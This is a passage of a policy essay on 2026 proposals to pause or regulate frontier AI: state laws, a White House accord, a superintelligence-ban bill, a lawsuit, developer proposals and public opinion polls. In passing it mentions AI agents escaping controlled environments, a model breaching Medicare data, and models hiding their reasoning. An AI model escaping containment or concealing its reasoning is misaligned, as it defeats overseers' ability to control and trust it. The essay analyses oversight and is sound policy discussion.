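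These duties could make a voluntary pledge like Anthropic's of 2023 enforceable. They also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep pledges out of the document the law covers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company could then drop a pledge from the second document without having to justify it to the state.

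Another weakness is California's narrow definition of an incident. A model's escape from control generally counts only if it involves a death, an injury, or deception that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that reads non-sensitive Medicare statistics probably doesn't meet this definition, so if the victim had been Californian, OpenAI might have had no duty under this law to report the breach.

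SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are not public, but they are probably the best official source on the unreleased models that worry employees. The law also protects staff who assess such risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it gives much less protection to anyone who talks to a news outlet such as Axios.

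### An accord without penalties

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues through voluntary commitments. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board will receive everyone's reports.

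The Accord applies to training, which the state laws mostly do not regulate, and it addresses the kind of failure that caused the Medicare breach. But the auditors report to the board, and the four commitments do not include publishing the auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or test methods, so each company can choose its own. The Accord does not specify what should happen to a training run if an auditor finds that the controls have failed.

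*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A moral commitment works better when outsiders can see whether someone has broken it. According to the agreement's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. He introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both bills went to committee.

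The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) sets out the terms of the House version. The bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same level as the EU's presumption and a tenth of California's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which would let the government force a company to dissolve.

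The sponsors justify the bill with that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and with the companies' own statements. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) quotes Sanders arguing that if AI executives admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. His office added that developers had promised to stop if safety required it, but that none had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words" (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)). That claim is too strong, because by then OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some RL training and Anthropic had paused its riskier RL work. A fairer criticism would be that the companies set the terms of their own pauses, including when to restart.

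The incidents are a good argument for pausing until developers can contain their agents. They are a weaker argument for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a containment failure in 2026 does not show that nobody will ever control a more capable system. To justify a permanent ban, the sponsors need to argue either that control is impossible in principle or that people shouldn't build superintelligence even if they could control it. Sanders told the Associated Press he didn't think people really wanted a superintelligence that could act independently of human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Whether people want one is a legitimate question for a legislature, and expertise alone can't settle it. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who thinks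 an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

The pause has a publicly visible condition for ending, which is better than relying on a developer's own confidence. But meeting that condition depends on politicians, who would have to fund the department, confirm its leaders and approve its rules. A President who disliked the department could leave it half-staffed, and the pause would continue whether or not AI had become safer. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which also waited for a new policy, lasted about two years longer than expected.

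A literal ban on modifying and fine-tuning models would also stop safety work on existing systems, unless regulators allowed exceptions, because developers largely use these methods to repair a model's bad behaviour. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much broader definition than that of the October 2025 open statement, which required AI to outperform people on essentially every mental task. Opponents could argue that the ban therefore covers models already on sale, and the department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

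The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda (Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. They would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

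Some members of Congress are more moderate. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### The President's case against

Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is competition with China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also says that onerous rules hinder American leadership and that inconsistent state laws are expensive to obey. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring a licence before a new model's release. The administration accepts some oversight, including a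 voluntary process for showing models to the government before release.

The argument about China is the right kind of reason for a public decision because anyone can understand and dispute it. In the earlier calculation, it amounts to a claim that λ, the share of a halt's benefit lost because others continue, is high and may exceed one. It is strongest against the Sanders bill's pause, which would begin in the United States alone and last for an unknown time. The bill would make international agreements and export controls national policy, but the pause would begin whether or not they were in place.

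Trump's argument is weaker against a short pause. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, a six-week pause would use up part of it and a two-year pause all of it. The President has not said how large a lead he considers necessary. His argument also does not apply to an agreement that China has joined, although the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was discouraging. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

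Delay can also harm people. When Ansari posted her call for a pause on X, one user replied that he had terminal lung cancer and that medical research using AI might save him. Researchers could still use today's models during a pause on training new ones, so the loss would be whatever the next generation could have added. That could be little or enough to save his life, and the bill's sponsors have not tried to estimate it.

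### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its most capable current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The order would last until the companies prove the technology is under human control, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*.

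The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs say that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on AI safety and computer security. They also say that constant AI crises force them to divert resources. This claim bears on whether they can sue, because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court counted diverted staff time as such a loss in a case brought by a doctors' association.

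Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and a 2023 interview in which Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that AI could destroy civilisation. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the fear absurd. But an executive's guess about extinction shows what the executive believes, and a judge will want to know how likely the harm is. The documented break-ins are better evidence, though they support an order to improve containment more clearly than an order to stop all progress.

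The requested order would also be hard to enforce. A model may be better at mathematics and worse at following instructions, so "more capable" needs a definition, as "more powerful than GPT-4" did in 2023. Phil Aronyanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, seems to recognise the problem, since he said that a halt must specify which work stops, how anyone will verify it and what happens to violators, and that this requires government inspectors. A court could appoint an expert to monitor compliance, but it has no inspectors of its own.

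A lawsuit has two advantages over a hearing. If the case survives the companies' attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, as the challengers did in the 2019 census case. The judge will also have to give reasons for the ruling. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

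States have made similar requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. The company resumed on 1 October, while Florida's motion was still pending. American courts are generally wary of claims to have stopped voluntarily, because a defendant can start again once the court is no longer involved. In October eight more states sued OpenAI. They want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values, though there is no agreed test for whether a model does.

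### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law for developers at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describe its five principles in detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
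2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models. Following a clear procedure, officials could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised voluntarily.
4. **A waiting period.** For roughly 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
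5. **Pacing.** Officials could stop the training or use of a model that had reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let an agency choose the levels.

The first principle requires an assessment before every new run, so a company that continues must give reasons too. The second and fifth would let officials stop a model while it is still in training, a power that the California, New York and EU laws do not give them. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible, but his plan would let an agency impose one on any developer that did not meet the required standard.

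The fourth principle is the most novel and far stricter than the 14-day wait Anthropic now observes. The hypothetical developer from the previous section finishes a new model every 70 days. If each model doubles the speed of research, the developer loses the equivalent of 30 days' work in every 70 under a 60-day wait, compared with seven under the 14-day rule. If each model speeds up research by only 10 per cent, the 60-day wait loses it between five and six days. With a 90-day wait, the next model is finished before researchers may use the current one, so they are always working with a model at least one generation old.

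This does limit the speed of development, and it protects an identifiable group, the people who need time to study a model before it shapes the next one. But Amodei has not explained why the range should be 60 to 90 days, or what finding would justify an extension. Without a standard for extensions, developers could not predict them and courts would struggle to review them.

Mowshowitz likes most of the list but doubts that the first three principles would constrain developers enough. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game, and he asks who would judge whether it was good enough. He notes that major developers already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing would change little unless a bad result had consequences. Casar objects that slowing down is not enough. "Blog posts are nice", he wrote. "Laws are better" (Common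 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Amodei agrees with him about laws, though not about bans, and wrote that only legislation could ensure that every developer complied. Anthropic's voluntary wait does not restrict Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October and one of whose managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

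### A limit that rises

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future". They proposed a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Developers would raise the limit in steps. Before each step, a company would have to prove that it could manage the risks at the new level, starting with proof that people can see and understand what the model is doing. They wrote that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it.

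The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, and its rising limit avoids the false choice between a permanent ban and no limit. The first test is well chosen, given what employees told Axios about models that hide their reasoning. A company that couldn't tell a model's real reasoning from a false explanation would have to stay at its current limit.

But UA.News points out that Altman and Brockman explain neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If developers judge their own proof, the proposal repeats OpenAI's September promise to restart "when we are confident" on a larger scale. The proposed measure, perplexity, is also unsuitable. It measures how well a model predicts text, and language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years, so it can't show how far a model is ahead of humans in the abilities that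 matter for control.

### Who would write the rules

In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues that Amodei's five principles would let companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut out everyone else. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. He says that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

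A company seeking regulatory capture would probably want one federal regulator that overrides the states, protection from lawsuits if it follows the rules, and a friendly auditor of its own choosing. Amodei's essay instead calls for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that a careless company should still have to pay for harm even if it obeyed that law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

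The bills that Anthropic lobbies for are better evidence than its essays. In October, a draft bill it was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its top lobbyists promised to revise it, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state law. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* says that Anthropic's proposed bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The Medicare breach would have fallen far short of that threshold. The draft therefore gives critics more to criticize than Amodei's essay does, although California's law defines catastrophe in much the same way and Anthropic did not write it alone.

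Limiting the rules to large companies protects most newcomers, but perhaps not all. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds of $500 million spare them the burden of compliance. They may be right if, for example, large customers start demanding the same paperwork from every supplier. Legislators could find out by asking start-ups in California what they have spent on compliance since January.

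Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could shut it down. Those officials could be too harsh or become too close to the companies. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank examiners, who work alongside the bank's staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks they supervised. Congress could reduce the risk of such deference by rotating evaluators between companies and requiring them to publish their disagreements with management.

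## Public opinion and citizens' panels on slowing AI

Officials who stop AI research, or refuse to, eventually answer to voters. In September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The number who wanted a halt is less clear, because their answers depended heavily on which other options pollsters offered.

### Slower, but not stopped

The Associated Press-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, as OpenAI was announcing its second training pause. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. NORC selects its panel by random sampling, so its figures are more trustworthy than those from online surveys of volunteers.

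CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. People preferred to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up.

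Other pollsters asked more directly about slowing or pausing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of a survey by the London firm Public First for Politico. Gallup asked about the trade-off between speed and safety rules in a survey that Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates to September 2025. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Its results need more caution because the institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence and released them alongside its public statement calling for one.

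| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
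| Gallup | September 2025; US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster |
| Future of Life Institute (campaigner) | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% in favour |

Public First asked the same question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. A pause was the most popular answer, but it did not clearly have a majority in any of these countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) puts support between 45.1 per cent in Germany and 50.8 per cent in Britain, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says that a majority of adults in these countries wanted a pause, which these figures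 don't support.

People in these six Western countries may also be gloomier about AI than people elsewhere. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This doesn't contradict the other polls, because a person can like AI and still want it to develop more slowly. But anyone who wants worldwide agreement before imposing or lifting a halt should not assume that American opinion is typical.

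### How the wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online opt-in panels. It offered them three policies in pairs. One was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. The second was mandatory safety standards, and the third was no regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the results:

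- The ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17.
- Standards beat the ban by 66 per cent to 21.
- Standards beat no regulation by 78 per cent to 8.

A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the first result, and an opponent the second. At least 42 per cent of the sample (63 minus 21) chose the ban in one pairing but not in the other. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since someone who likes standards best and no regulation least would answer this way. The three results together form a consistent ranking.

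The standards option was also attractive because it offered guardrails that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Many supporters of a pause doubt that anyone yet knows how to write such standards. The 66 per cent therefore chose standards over a ban assuming that standards would work, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

The same voters sounded much stricter when they had only one proposal to consider. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. "Smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's", so some people could consistently support one limit and not the other. It is also easy to agree with a statement that mentions no alternative or drawback. Demand Progress, another campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether companies should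 have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public"; 76 per cent said yes and 12 per cent said no (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). The question did not mention what would happen if nobody could supply the proof.

The phrase "until proven safe" probably also increases support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's question included it and got 64 per cent support, while 48 per cent of Americans supported Public First's pause "to reduce risks" a year later. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two polls and would, if anything, have raised the later figure. But the 16-point gap can't be attributed to the phrase alone, because Public First also reminded people of the benefits they would give up, and its pause option included the claim that AI was already good enough, which some supporters of a pause may not believe.

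The institute also reported that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI now, in answer to a separate question that happened to produce the same number. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 per cent into 34 per cent who would allow development once it is shown to be safe and controllable, and 30 per cent who would never allow it. (Transformer discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher.) The difference matters if lifting a ban requires "strong public buy-in", as the institute's statement proposed, because proof of safety would not persuade people who meant "never".

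Gallup's respondents preferred rules to speed by 80 per cent to 9, but mentioning rival countries can reverse the result. In March 2026 RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between "limited government regulation" and strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". They preferred limited regulation by 43 per cent to 33, with 23 per cent unsure, according to Napolitan News Service (2026).

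Mentioning China does not always turn Americans against caution. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported a similar result from a February poll of 1,741 registered voters. Fox's question gave an advantage for each option, whereas RMG's gave a drawback for strict rules and none for light ones. RMG also asked about "strict" and "limited" regulation, and a moderate voter may well prefer limited regulation regardless of what China does.

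Adding detail to a survey question does not always reduce support for slowing AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of an older AI Policy Institute question. In both, 72 per cent wanted to slow development, but the share who wanted to speed it up rose from 8 to 15 per cent in the more detailed version.

### Sincere warnings, distrusted companies

None of these pollsters reported asking about a specific pause, such as OpenAI's in August and September, or whether people believed the company's reasons for it. None could have asked about Anthropic's delay, which became public in late October. Reuters/Ipsos came closest, finding that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but this doesn't show how many knew that any company had paused work.

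Public First asked whether people who work in AI laboratories believe that AI will "kill us all" or such warnings are marketing. According to Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026), people in all six countries were more inclined to think the warnings sincere, although Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

Trust in the companies is much lower. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. People may believe an engineer who says the work is dangerous and still doubt that her employer will act on the warning. So if a company announces a pause, many people will probably accept that the danger is real but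 want someone else to check what the company does about it. Gallup found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

Voters may also support a slowdown for reasons other than those the AI companies gave. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. A six-week delay to improve security against theft would not protect Theusch's job. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't assume that the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast endorse the companies' reasons for stopping.

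The public also has little faith in the politicians who might take over. Only 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle it better, the most common answer was neither, at 39 per cent.

### From polls to panels

Most polls record what people think before anyone has explained the subject to them. In its August 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents first, describing benefits such as new drugs, earlier detection of tumours and several trillion dollars of economic growth, and then widespread concerns. The briefing gave some background to the 31 per cent who had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. But respondents couldn't question whoever wrote it, or ask for a policy that wasn't on the list.

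Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually draw members by lot to roughly resemble the population, and give them several days to hear rival experts, question them and agree on recommendations. The Cambridge review board worked in much the same way, although an official chose its members. It added its own conditions to the NIH's rules. The AI Policy Institute's poll results changed a lot depending on the alternatives offered, so the freedom to answer "neither" may be a panel's most useful advantage over a poll.

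A panel on pausing AI would face two difficulties that the Cambridge board did not. First, much of the evidence belongs to the companies, which redact it even for professional evaluators. The panel could still hear from an evaluator who had seen the evidence, and it could report that it had not been told enough to decide. Second, the panel would need someone to act on its answer, as Cambridge's council did. Before a panel advised on a company's training run, the company, or a regulator with power over it, would need to promise at least to reply in public.

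Organisers would also have to show that the hearings affected members' views. They could ask members the same questions before and after the hearings, and also ask a comparable group that had heard no evidence. Otherwise, a panel's eventual support for a pause might only reflect that month's news.

### Whether lay people can judge

Sceptics say that the public isn't competent to judge a halt. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes the narrower claim that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will cause human extinction. That claim is plainly right. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and nobody should use that figure to calculate the risk.

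Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) compares the fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and invokes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who held that a representative betrays voters if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. Burke's principle allows a politician to defy the polls, but it doesn't settle whether AI research should be paused. It also requires him to exercise judgement. The column praises Trump for dismissing the danger as a "hoax", but that gives voters no judgement to examine. The column also lists eugenics among the bad ideas that were once popular, but many eminent scientists supported eugenics too, so the example is as much a warning against deferring to experts as against deferring to the public.

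Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, offers a version that polls can test. Dima reports his view that people fear AI because they have heard frightening stories and have not yet felt the benefits. He points out that in every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of people rarely or never use AI. If he is right, people who know AI better should worry less. The evidence is mixed:

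- The Future of Life Institute says that its better-informed respondents saw both more benefits and more dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. That counts against Chilson, though it comes from a campaigner.
- In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over. That fits his theory if the young use AI more.
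- AP-NORC and Fox both found the opposite pattern on pace, with people under 30 keener on caution than older people. CBS found that views did not closely follow age.

The opposing argument is that lay people need not assess the technical evidence, only say how much risk they will accept and whether the reasons they hear answer their questions. People seem to see their own role in roughly the same way. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the reverse. No expert can show that either group is mistaken, because they are weighing one good against another. In Canada and Britain, 53 per cent would let their own country fall behind for the sake of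 safety, while nearly half of Trump's voters would want the United States to stay ahead even if that meant taking risks.

This division of labour is sensible but imperfect. A person who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe but refuse one in a hundred can't decide whether to support a pause until she knows which the risk is. She also needs an estimate of λ, the share of a halt's benefit lost because others continue, which depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. The experts disagree. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused people who issue such warnings of exaggerating.

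Pollsters could get around part of this problem by asking a conditional question, such as how likely a disaster would have to be before people wanted training to stop, and for how long. The answers would still be useful after experts revised their estimates. A developer could compare them with any risk estimate it has published for its next training run.
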